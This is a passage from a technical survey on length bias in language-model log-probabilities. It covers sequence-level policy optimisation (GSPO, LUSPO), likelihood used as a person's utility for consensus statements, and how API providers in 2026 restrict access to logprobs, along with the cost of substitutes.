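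−log σ(log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)))

This is close to SimPO without a margin, but it is more sensitive when tokens are predictable. At p = 0.8, a small change in the average log-probability changes the log-odds by five times as much.

LCPO shortened answers by 52% on MATH-500 and 53% on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4% on the first and rose from 91.8% to 93.0% on the second. Across six maths tests, answers were 54% shorter on average, and accuracy fell by about a third of a point on average. The theory behind the method is weaker than these results, because the argument that fine-tuning converges badly contains an error. It requires p, the 1,000th root of the product of 1,000 token probabilities, to exceed 0.993, but then applies that limit to the product itself. A p of 0.993 allows a product as low as 0.0009.

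### A thousand small changes

In reinforcement learning, a trainer often makes several updates from one batch of responses. Each update moves the policy further from the old policy that generated them. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each response by an importance ratio, π(y | x) / π_old(y | x), which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

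For a whole response, this ratio is a product over tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, it is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each becomes 1% less likely, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Changes in both directions partly cancel, and with 500 tokens up and 500 down the ratio is 0.95. The spread still grows quickly with length. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) works it out for independent, normally distributed log-ratios with standard deviation s. The variance of the product over t tokens is

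e^(t·s²) − 1

With s = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the ratio averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 148, so a few responses would dominate the update.

GRPO avoids the product by using a separate ratio for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO, which keeps one ratio per response but takes its |y|-th root, where |y| is the number of tokens. In the examples above, the ratios of 21,000 and 0.00004 become 1.01 and 0.99, and the standard deviation of 148 becomes 0.003. GSPO also clips the ratio, so a response stops moving the policy further in the rewarded direction once its ratio leaves a narrow range around 1.

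Alibaba's Qwen team reports that GSPO trained more stably than GRPO, especially on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The team credits GSPO with part of the improvement in its Qwen3 models. *Glasseek* (2026), a training recipe for search agents, also uses GSPO because the root reduces variance and keeps responses of different lengths on a comparable scale.

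### The length bias left by the root

The root keeps the ratio manageable but reintroduces the effect of length in two places. One is the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model. Differentiating GSPO's ratio produces a factor of 1/|y|, so each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Per token, the update therefore reinforces short correct answers more than long correct ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short wrong ones.

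Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, note that GRPO has the same factor but expect the two effects to roughly balance there. GSPO upsets this balance because it clips whole responses, and trainers usually set the lower limit closer to 1 than the upper one. Clipping therefore removes more wrong answers than right ones, so the push towards short right answers dominates. Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length |y|, which cancels the factor exactly. Every token then counts equally, as in the standard formula for the gradient of expected reward, which uses the summed log-probability.

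They compared the methods on three models:

| Model | Tests | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 4 | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 2 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 6 | 43.6% | 45.6% | not given | not given |

The third model, which also reads images, was trained under both GSPO and GRPO, with everything but the loss held constant. Its responses shrank steadily during training under GSPO and grew under GRPO, which is good evidence that the loss affects length. The data also affect length, since the shrinkage disappeared when Liu and colleagues added harder maths problems.

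The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. LUSPO's responses were 51% and 63% longer for the two text models, and longer reasoning often helps on competition maths, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning that another method could also encourage. LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of the six image tests and below GSPO on one. For the GSPO comparison on that test, the paper's table lists a gain of 0.7 points, but its scores show a loss of 1.3.

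The root also affects which responses get clipped. Liu and colleagues set GSPO's limits at 0.998 and 1.0025. Raising these to the power of the length gives the change in a whole response's probability that they allow:

| Tokens | At the lower limit | At the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

*VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) object to this. If the average log-ratio is 0.002, GSPO gives a 100-token response and a 5,000-token response the same weight, although their true ratios are 1.2 and 22,000. Each method instead applies the same function to the true ratio at every length. VESPO's is W^a × exp(b(1 − W)), where W is the true ratio and a and b are settings. If a and b are both 1, for example, the two responses get weights of 0.98 and almost zero. This limits the effect of extreme ratios, but long responses reach them more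 often, so the function would tend to reduce long responses to near-zero weight more often.

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends the root on the grounds that its error stays bounded when updates are small, but the bound depends on length. At the same average log-ratio of 0.002, the true ratio and its root differ by only 0.10 for a 50-token segment. The defence therefore applies better to that paper's method, which takes the root over single reasoning segments, than to GSPO.

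Another option is to correct each token only for the text up to that point. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to the current token, which removes the bias and has less variance than the product over the whole response. For late tokens in a long response, the product still has many factors. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* takes the t-th root of the product at token t, which controls the variance but makes the correction inexact again.

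The size of the weights may matter less than this debate implies. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on maths using GSPO's clipping with and without the importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset, but the result is plausible because GSPO's weights rarely move far from 1 when the limits are this tight. If the result holds more widely, length affects GSPO mainly through the factor of 1/|y| and through which responses are clipped. Short responses are clipped more often because their average log-ratios vary more. If token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average has a standard deviation of 0.005 over 100 tokens and 0.0005 over 10,000. With Liu and colleagues' limits, random variation alone would put most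 of the short responses outside the range and almost none of the long ones.

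## Treating likelihood as a person's utility

Some researchers use likelihood to represent what a particular person wants. They put the person's written opinion in the prompt and use forced scoring to get the probability a model assigns to a statement written by someone else. They take a high likelihood as a sign that the person would agree with the statement. With scores for everyone in a group, an algorithm can search for a statement that suits them all. Candidate statements can be any length, so the choice between raw probabilities and averages can change which one the algorithm selects.

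Blair and Larson (2025) use this idea to write consensus statements in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They model writing as a series of token choices (a Markov decision process, or MDP) and take their standards of fairness from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

### Utilities, lotteries and the core

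Let Pᵢ(y) be the probability of statement y when the prompt contains person i's opinion. Blair and Larson define two utilities:

- **Probability utility:** Pᵢ(y), the product of the token probabilities.
- **Log utility:** β log Pᵢ(y), the sum of the token log-probabilities times a positive constant β.

Neither has a correction for length.

To choose a single statement, they maximise egalitarian welfare, which is the log utility of the person who likes the statement least. For lotteries, which draw one statement at random with chosen probabilities, they maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected probability utility. Log utilities would not work here because they are negative, and the product of two negative numbers rises as both become more negative.

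A lottery that maximises Nash welfare is in the ex-ante core, which means that no group could do better with its share of the lottery. Among n people, a group of s controls a share of s/n. It can block lottery p if there is another lottery q such that

(s/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one. One person out of two controls half, so that person can block a lottery only if some alternative is worth more than twice as much to them.

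The conference version of the paper, Blair and Larson (2026), illustrates the method with one person who wants solar power and another who wants nuclear. The winning compromise is "invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio", with utilities of 0.56 and 0.63. "Wait and see" has a utility of 0.10 for both. The example assigns one probability to each whole phrase, which hides the effect of length. If each of the compromise's eight words had a probability of 0.7 for both people, its utility would be 0.06, and "wait and see" would win.

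### A short statement and a long one

Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose between two statements. The short one has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given either person's opinion. The long one has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7 given Ana's opinion and 0.6 given Ben's. If utility is the average log-probability per token, both people prefer the long statement.

| Utility | Short, Ana | Short, Ben | Long, Ana | Long, Ben | Best lottery |
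|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻²³ | All on the short statement |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | All on the long statement |

Egalitarian welfare also favors the short statement with sums, where the lowest log utility is −6.9 for the short statement and −51.1 for the long one. It favors the long statement with averages, where the values are −0.69 and −0.51. To tie with the short statement on raw probability, the long one would need a geometric mean token probability of 93%.

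Length distorts the ratios between each person's own utilities, and the best lottery under Nash welfare depends only on those ratios. The raw utilities are tiny, but their scale doesn't matter, since multiplying all of Ana's utilities by a trillion would not change the best lottery.

The core guarantee survives the switch to geometric means. If p maximises Nash welfare, a small step from p towards any other lottery q can't raise the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. This implies that

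U₁(q)/U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(q)/Uₙ(p) ≤ n

If a group of s people could block p with q, each of their ratios would be at least n/s and at least one would be larger, so their ratios would add up to more than n. The other ratios can't be negative, so the full sum would also exceed n, which is impossible. No group can therefore block p. The argument needs only non-negative utilities and a lottery p that gives everyone positive utility. Geometric means meet both conditions.

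However, the guarantee now concerns a different utility. If utility is the geometric mean, the all-short lottery is outside the core, because Ana and Ben would both gain by switching to the long statement. If utility is the raw probability, the all-long lottery is outside the core, because both would gain by switching to the short one.

Geometric means also make the guarantee weaker. If the geometric means of five people all lie between 0.3 and 0.8, one person's fifth of the lottery is worth at most 0.16 to them. Any statement is worth at least 0.3 to them, so no individual can ever block anything. Raw probabilities, in contrast, exaggerate differences between statements. Two 100-token statements at 0.7 and 0.6 per token differ in raw probability by a factor of 5 million, so someone with those utilities would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of the first to the certainty of the second. Neither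 scale is based on evidence about how strongly people feel.

### The test against human ratings

The theory uses raw probabilities and their logarithms, but Blair and Larson use averages in their experiments with real statements. They also tested the core with raw probabilities, but in a simulation where every statement had four tokens, so length could not matter.

To test whether likelihood tracks agreement, they used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to paraphrase people's views, gave it one person's opinion, and computed the average log-probability of each statement as the paraphrase. They then measured the rank correlation between each person's five ratings and the corresponding log-probabilities.

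The correlation rose as Blair and Larson included more of the opinion, from the last quarter of its words to the whole text. This is encouraging, because a score that measured only fluency would not improve with a longer opinion. But even with the full opinion, it was no higher than about 0.4, which they call "somewhat low". If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the score puts about 64% of pairs in the right order.

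The test probably reveals little about length. The data came from Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, who describe statements of three sentences each, so their lengths were presumably similar. (They also describe 100 participants and a seven-point scale, so the two papers may use different versions of the data.)

### Beam search and the score it optimised

Blair and Larson next compared ways of writing a consensus statement, using three questions with four or five participants each. They judged each statement by its egalitarian perplexity, which is the highest of its perplexities given each participant's opinion, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87, and a search that looked four tokens ahead averaged 4.18. Choosing the best of four complete drafts gave 6.35. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts group statements and refines them through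 critiques and votes, scored 15.69 in its original form and 9.67 in a version that used the same Llama model as the other methods.

Beam search chose its tokens using egalitarian perplexity, and the same model computed the final scores. Best-of-4 also used this measure, but only to choose among finished drafts. The comparison therefore shows how well each method lowers egalitarian perplexity, which may not be what people want from a consensus statement.

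The statements themselves give reason for doubt. Two of the five participants answered yes when asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy. In the first run, beam search wrote "We are not living in a golden age of democracy" and omitted those two participants' view, while best-of-4 acknowledged both sides. Yet beam search averaged 3.22 on this question and best-of-4 averaged 8.57.

All five participants favoured close ties between Britain and Europe, and every method produced a statement calling for stronger ones. The scores still ranged from 2.66 to 15.71, so they must largely reflect wording. The lookahead search's statement ended with three sentences beginning "Let's", the kind of filler that raises an average, and it scored better than the best-of-4 statement.

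In one further comparison, the measure and the theory seem to rank two statements differently. Using suggestions from 41 people for improving a county in Kentucky, beam search produced a 78-word statement with an egalitarian perplexity of 3.29, and best-of-4 produced a 44-word statement with a perplexity of 6.17. Lower perplexity is better, so the measure ranks beam search first. But if each word is about one token, the lowest log utility is roughly −93 for the beam search statement and −80 for the best-of-4 statement, so best-of-4 ranks first by the theory's utility.

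The paper's appendix reports a more independent test, in which Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions and both Gemma and Llama computed the perplexities. GPT-4.1 then ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the worst rank a statement received for any participant, averaged over questions and runs.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
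|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Lookahead search | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search beat best-of-5 when Gemma computed the perplexity but lost when Llama computed it, so much of its advantage was specific to the model that guided it. The judge ranked beam search slightly above best-of-5, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. It ranked the lookahead search last.

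The table also contains the best evidence in favour of likelihood. Choosing among 50 drafts instead of 5 improved the worst rank by two places, so likelihood seems to help choose among finished drafts, but optimising it token by token appears to exploit its weaknesses.

Widening the beam from 4 to 8 candidates raised Gemma's perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson attribute the increase to the early removal of promising candidates. Their published algorithm ranks finished and unfinished statements together by summed log-probability, so early stopping may also contribute, as in machine translation.

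Judge models have biases too. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, found that win rates varied considerably depending on which model wrote each statement. Gemma wrote all the statements in the table, which avoids that problem, but no people rated them.

### What else makes a statement likely

To justify reading likelihood as utility, Blair and Larson cite *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which proves that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward. The result holds even for a model with random weights, so it can't establish that the reward is the utility of the person in the prompt.

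Even if a prompted model did behave like the best policy for that person's reward, its log-probability would, by DPO's formula, mix the reward with log π_ref, which measures how likely the statement is regardless of who the person is. That term is lower for long statements and higher for fluent prose and familiar phrases, so the log-probability alone is a poor substitute for the reward. Even training on people's choices may not fix this. Meng, Xia and Chen cite evidence that in DPO-trained models, average log-likelihood is no better than chance at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones.

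Similar wording can also be mistaken for agreement. The original Habermas Machine's statement on Europe repeats one participant's sentences almost word for word. A model given those sentences as context would predict the statement easily, whatever position the statement took.

People who write the candidates can exploit such effects if they know how the scoring works. Li and colleagues warn, for example, that length bias in recommendation systems could encourage sellers to use unnaturally short titles.

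### Subtracting the score from a neutral prompt

DPO's formula suggests scoring each statement again with a neutral prompt and subtracting the result, which is the PMI correction with a person's opinion as the prompt. Suppose a neutral prompt gives the short statement's tokens a probability of 0.45 and the long statement's tokens 0.65. Subtracting the summed log-probabilities gives:

| Person | Short statement | Long statement |
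|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.1 | +7.4 |
| Ben | +1.1 | −8.0 |

Ben's apparent preference for the long statement has disappeared, because that statement was predictable for anyone and his opinion made it less so. The egalitarian rule now picks the short statement. If the utility is the ratio of the two probabilities, the best lottery gives each statement about a one-half chance.

Subtraction doesn't settle whether to sum or average over tokens. Ana's total is higher for the long statement, but her average gain per token is higher for the short one (0.11 nats, compared with 0.07). The formula supports using the total, but only if the prompted model reflects her reward.

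The evidence for subtraction is indirect. Blair and Larson ran another experiment comparing token log-probabilities under a short user profile and an "empty" one. With the profile "morning", for example, they replaced "spaghetti" with "pancakes" in a sentence about a meal. The difference in log-probability between the two prompts changed most at the replaced words. They take this as support for using the bare log-probability, but they measured the subtracted score. They also used the absolute size of the change, so the test would not reveal whether a profile pushed the score in the wrong direction.

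*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a preference model by subtracting scores. It scores an answer with a prompt such as "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts the same answer's score with "You are an AI assistant". It repeats this for about 40 attributes, then weights each attribute by how much more it favours the answers a person chose than the ones they rejected. For one real user, 50 examples were enough to predict about 70% of choices. With 40 examples from each of six real users, conventional reward models did little better than chance, while *Drift* still worked.

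These results show that subtracted scores can carry information about preferences. But Drift also learns from each person's choices, which a prompt containing only an opinion does not supply. Drift sums log-ratios without dividing by length, so examples with long answers can dominate the weights. The weights can also reflect a real preference about length. For example, "concise" had a strong positive weight for a user who was learning a language.

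*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) instead subtracts the score under an opposing prompt, which should also cancel much of the effect of length. None of these papers compares subtracted and unsubtracted scores against the same human ratings. The data from the 42 participants would allow that comparison if one computed only one extra score per statement.

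### Asking for a rating instead

A model can also predict a person's rating directly. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's survey answers and ratings of four statements, then asked it to predict the rating of a fifth as a single digit from 0 to 6. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If 4 has a probability of 0.6 and 5 has 0.4, the prediction is 4.4. As with answering by letter in a multiple-choice test, the statement's length has no direct effect on the score. The method also doesn't need a model that can score supplied text, which usually means one with open weights.

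The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average and ordered 86.7% of pairs with different ratings correctly. They ordered 83.3% correctly when both ratings were for the same statement, so the popularity of the statements alone does not explain the accuracy. This accuracy is much higher than the roughly 64% implied by the likelihood test, although GPT-4o is a stronger model and had more information about each person.

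Length can still influence the model's judgement. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. They therefore ask for separate scores from 1 to 6 for agreement and for how much of the person's detail the statement includes. With their settings,

utility = agreement − (6 − specificity)/5

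A vague statement with an agreement of 6 and a specificity of 1 scores 5.0, and a detailed one with an agreement of 5.5 and a specificity of 6 scores 5.5. They also evaluated their system with a separate rating prompt, so that it would not benefit from being judged on the score it optimised.

Another method, in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), has an agent write a verdict on each statement and converts the verdict into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing meanings.

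Ratings may still not form a consistent utility. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and how much to exchange one for another. The price of an exchange should equal the difference between the two items' prices, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. Such inconsistencies matter more for Nash welfare, which depends on the ratios between utilities, than for Fish and colleagues' method of choosing statements, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

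## Scoring text when the model is only available through an API

Length corrections need a log-probability to adjust. Developers use the strongest models through an API, a service that takes a prompt and returns the model's output. The companies that run these services now mostly withhold log-probabilities.

### Four levels of access

APIs that return token log-probabilities call them logprobs. A provider allows one of four levels of access, and that level determines what a user can compute.

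| Access | What the user gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every next-token distribution, and a model the user can change | Everything covered so far, including training |
| Forced scoring | Token log-probabilities of any supplied text | Ranking written-out options, PMI, likelihood as utility, rewarding another model's reasoning |
| Own-output logprobs | Log-probabilities of the generated tokens and a few alternatives | Flagging doubtful answers, choosing among samples, answering by letter |
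| Text only | The output | Counting repeated answers, asking for a confidence or a rating |

Logprobs for a model's own output can't replace forced scoring, because the alternatives at each position are conditioned on the tokens the model generated before it. Suppose a model answers a question with "New York". The alternatives at the first position may include "Los", but those at the second position all follow "New". The response therefore doesn't include the probability of "Angeles" after "Los", so the user can't score "Los Angeles".

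Asking a chat model to continue a supplied text, one token at a time, doesn't work well either. *Using logprobs* (2023), an OpenAI tutorial, now archived, asked GPT-4o mini to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV show". The model gave a probability of 49% to "is" and the same probability to "My", which would restart the sentence. The chat request measured how likely "is" was as the first word of a reply, whereas forced scoring would have measured how likely it was as the next word of the sentence.

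Some older interfaces could score text supplied by the user. The Python package cappr, for example, ranks supplied completions through OpenAI's earlier text-completion interface. OpenAI's current chat interface returns logprobs only for tokens that the model generates, according to its autumn 2026 reference page, *Create chat completion*. It also accepts a predicted output, but this only speeds up generation and counts how many of the supplied tokens matched.

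When the API returns only text, the user can't apply length normalisation. The average log-probability is S/n, where S is the total log-probability and n is the number of tokens, and the user knows n but not S. Any score computed from n alone would give two 100-token answers the same value, however different their probabilities.

### What the providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI's recent models can write hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers set the amount with a parameter called reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, developers can request logprobs only if the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two never return logprobs.

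The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out logprobs for GPT-6 Astra specifically. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, at the same basic prices for input and output. Developers who upgraded from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol lost access to logprobs. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the example model in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, so developers need to test whether it returns them.

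User reports suggest that the rule is older than GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that no reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview. Another discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, was active in March 2026 and includes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

Some GPT-5 versions reportedly return logprobs with reasoning off. In the same discussion, one user got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on all of these except GPT-5.1. A later test on GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives, so the errors seem more likely to be bugs than a deliberate restriction.

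There is less evidence about structured outputs, which force a response to follow a given data format. The post *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a January 2026 test in which GPT-5.1 received the same greeting with and without a required format. The response had nine logprobs without the format and none with it, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with a format. This matters because developers often use structured outputs to get the short labels whose probabilities they want. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't mention such a restriction, so developers would need to test whether it still applies. Asking for a one-word label in plain text avoids the problem.

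Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, in a late-2026 version that uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its example, lists logprobs as "ignored". The request succeeds, but the logprobs field in the response is always empty. Anthropic directs developers to its own interface for some other ignored settings, such as the output format, but not for logprobs.

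Google offered logprobs and later withdrew them. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on 16 July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In 2026, users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for logprobs from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail.

Later that year, J_Kvt, a developer who could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one matches the errors. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on 13 October (Google, 2026).

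| Models | Logprobs | Date and type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Official guide, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Own output, with reasoning off | Official guide, November 2026 |
| Claude, through the compatibility layer | No | Official documentation, late 2026 |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Reply on Google's forum, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | None |

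None of the three companies gives a reason in these statements, but withholding logprobs makes a model harder to copy, because a competitor can then train only on its text.

### Missing tokens and placeholder values

Even when OpenAI returns logprobs, it includes at most 20 alternatives at each position. If the generated token is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI returns −9999.0 instead of its log-probability.

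One such placeholder can ruin a score. If a 200-token answer contains one and the other 199 tokens average −0.5 nats, the average for the whole answer is

(−9999 − 199 × 0.5) / 200 = −50.5

One placeholder distorts the average log-probability of a short answer more than that of a long one. The average would be about −500 for a 20-token answer and −5.5 for a 2,000-token one. But longer answers are more likely to contain an improbable token, so placeholders can bias a comparison toward either short or long answers.

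The returned alternatives give an upper limit for the missing value. If the 20th most likely token has a probability of 0.0005, the generated token's probability can't be higher, so its log-probability is at most −7.6. Using −7.6 in place of −9999 gives an average of −0.54, which is slightly too high but much closer to the true value. Mudireddy and colleagues used a similar substitution with the top 100 tokens. Dropping the token instead would give −0.50 and leave the most surprising part of the answer out of the score.

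The end token can also be missing. OpenAI's example response from GPT-6 Sol, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", has nine tokens whose log-probabilities sum to −0.41, which is a probability of 67%. The list stops at the question mark, so 67% is the probability that a reply begins with these words, not that it consists of only these words.

Some users think that the reported values are not the model's real probabilities. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, one user inferred that OpenAI hides special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, and rescales the rest. If a hidden token had a probability of 30%, a visible token with a true probability of 35% would appear as 50%. The ratio between any two visible tokens would stay the same, so choosing between answer letters would still work, but applying a fixed confidence threshold would not. OpenAI's example lists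 an end marker among the alternatives at one position, so at least in that example, not every special token is hidden.

The limit of 20 also determines which confidence measures a developer can compute. DeepConf often uses exactly the 20 most likely tokens, so it stays within the limit, but self-certainty and exact entropy need probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Google's API reference lists an average log-probability for each response, alongside the log-probabilities of individual tokens. For models that still return the average, a developer can multiply it by the number of tokens to get the sum. Google also supplies a token count, but the developer should check that it covers the same tokens as the average.

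### Confidence after hidden reasoning

Logprobs for a visible answer can mislead even when every value is exact. If the model reasons before answering, each answer token's probability depends on reasoning that the user may not see. Let x be the prompt, r the hidden reasoning and y the answer. The logprobs of the answer add up to log P(y | x, r) for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. The probability of the answer given only the prompt is a sum over every piece of reasoning it could have written:

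P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning leads to the answer 12 and 40% leads to 15. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the model states that number with a probability of 99% and the other one with 1%. The probability of 15 given only the prompt is

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.402

But if the reasoning happens to lead to 15, the visible answer has a log-probability of −0.01, which looks like 99% confidence. Dividing by length can't correct this, because the uncertainty was in the reasoning, which the score doesn't include.

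No one can compute the full sum over possible reasoning texts, because at 0.3 nats per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning have about e³⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, plausible versions. With full weights, a researcher can sample several reasoning texts, use forced scoring to get the answer's probability after each one, and average the probabilities, as JEPO does in training. An API user can't do this if the provider hides the reasoning. A summary of the reasoning, which Anthropic offers through its own interface, doesn't help because the model's answer depended on the original text.

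Turning reasoning off makes OpenAI's logprobs available, but they then describe an answer written without reasoning, which may differ from the one the model would give with reasoning. For example, a low probability for "15" from GPT-6 Sol without reasoning is weak evidence of how often the model would reach 15 with reasoning.

### What the substitutes cost

Developers without usable logprobs have four main substitutes. The table gives rough costs for checking answers to 1,000 questions, assuming 200 tokens per question and 500 per answer. At the prices OpenAI announced on 22 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

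| Substitute | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with an open model | Hardware only | Hardware only | The same biases as any log-probability |
| Counting 20 new answers per question | $100 | $5 | Long answers rarely agree completely |
| Asking for a confidence afterwards | $1.45 | $0.07 | One number has to cover more claims |
| Using a judge that reasons for 500 tokens | $6.40 | $0.32 | Often favours long answers, sometimes short ones |

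Hidden reasoning adds to these figures because OpenAI bills it as output. If each of the 20 new answers needed 2,000 reasoning tokens, counting would cost five times as much.

### Borrowing an open model's log-probabilities

An open model can score any text, including an answer written by GPT-6 or Claude, in one pass and without generating anything. All the length corrections can then be used again, though they still fail in the same ways.

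The score measures how predictable the text is for the open model, not the confidence of the model that wrote it. In Mudireddy and colleagues' experiment, for example, Llama assigned surprisingly low probabilities to text from ChatGPT. Scores from two open models can also disagree, as Gemma's and Llama's did for the consensus statements in Blair and Larson's test (2025).

Length bias can also affect scores when one model scores another's text. In Wang and colleagues' experiment (2026), a small Qwen model scored other models' solutions, and its average log-probabilities favoured long reasoning steps. Omitting the first token of each step, or using their regression correction, would therefore be sensible here.

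Scoring with an open model is also harder when the API hides the reasoning. If the API returns only "The answer is 17", the open model scores 17 without the calculation that led to it. It may then assign a low probability to a correct answer to a hard problem and a high probability to a common wrong answer.

Scoring the text with an open model instead works better when the researcher doesn't need the API model's own confidence. For example, a researcher who uses likelihood as a proxy for a person's utility can have GPT-6 Astra write candidate statements and an open model score them, because the scoring model only has to stand in for the person.

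### Counting repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. For exact long strings this is hopeless. An answer with probability p appears about once in 1/p samples. The following costs assume an average of −0.5 nats per token and GPT-6 Luna's output price, and ignore the prompt:

| Tokens in the answer | Samples needed to see it once, on average | Cost |
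|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22,000 | $0.22 |
| 40 | 490 million | $9,700 |
| 60 | 11 trillion | $320 million |

Seeing an answer once is also not enough to estimate its probability. An estimate accurate to about 10% requires seeing the answer around 100 times, so these costs would be about 100 times higher.

Counting works well for short final answers. If an answer appears in 60 of 100 samples, its probability is about 60%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 20 samples, the standard error is 11 points. An answer that never appears in 100 samples probably has a probability below 3%, but 100 samples are too few to distinguish 1% from one in a billion.

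Counting even has an advantage over logprobs when the model reasons before answering. Each sample uses new reasoning, so the share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability across all possible reasoning. In the example above, 15 would appear in about 40% of samples, whereas its logprob corresponded to a probability of 99%.

For longer answers, the user can group sampled answers by meaning and count how many fall in each group, as in the version of semantic entropy that needs no log-probabilities. Each sample counts once whatever its length, which removes the bias from multiplying token probabilities. But length can still affect the grouping. If two samples agree on any given claim 95% of the time, independently of the other claims, two ten-claim answers agree on everything only about 60% of the time. Long answers therefore split into more groups and look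 less certain than short ones, even when each claim is equally reliable. Comparing the answers claim by claim avoids this, but requires more calls to the model that groups them.

Providers also limit how users can sample. OpenAI allows up to 128 responses per request in its chat interface and charges for all the tokens generated. Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one, so each sample needs its own request. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting. The counts of sampled answers therefore describe the model under the provider's settings, which is what a user of the service wants to know. But they don't recover the underlying model's probabilities, because settings that cut off unlikely tokens can keep some answers from appearing.

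### Asking for a confidence or a verdict

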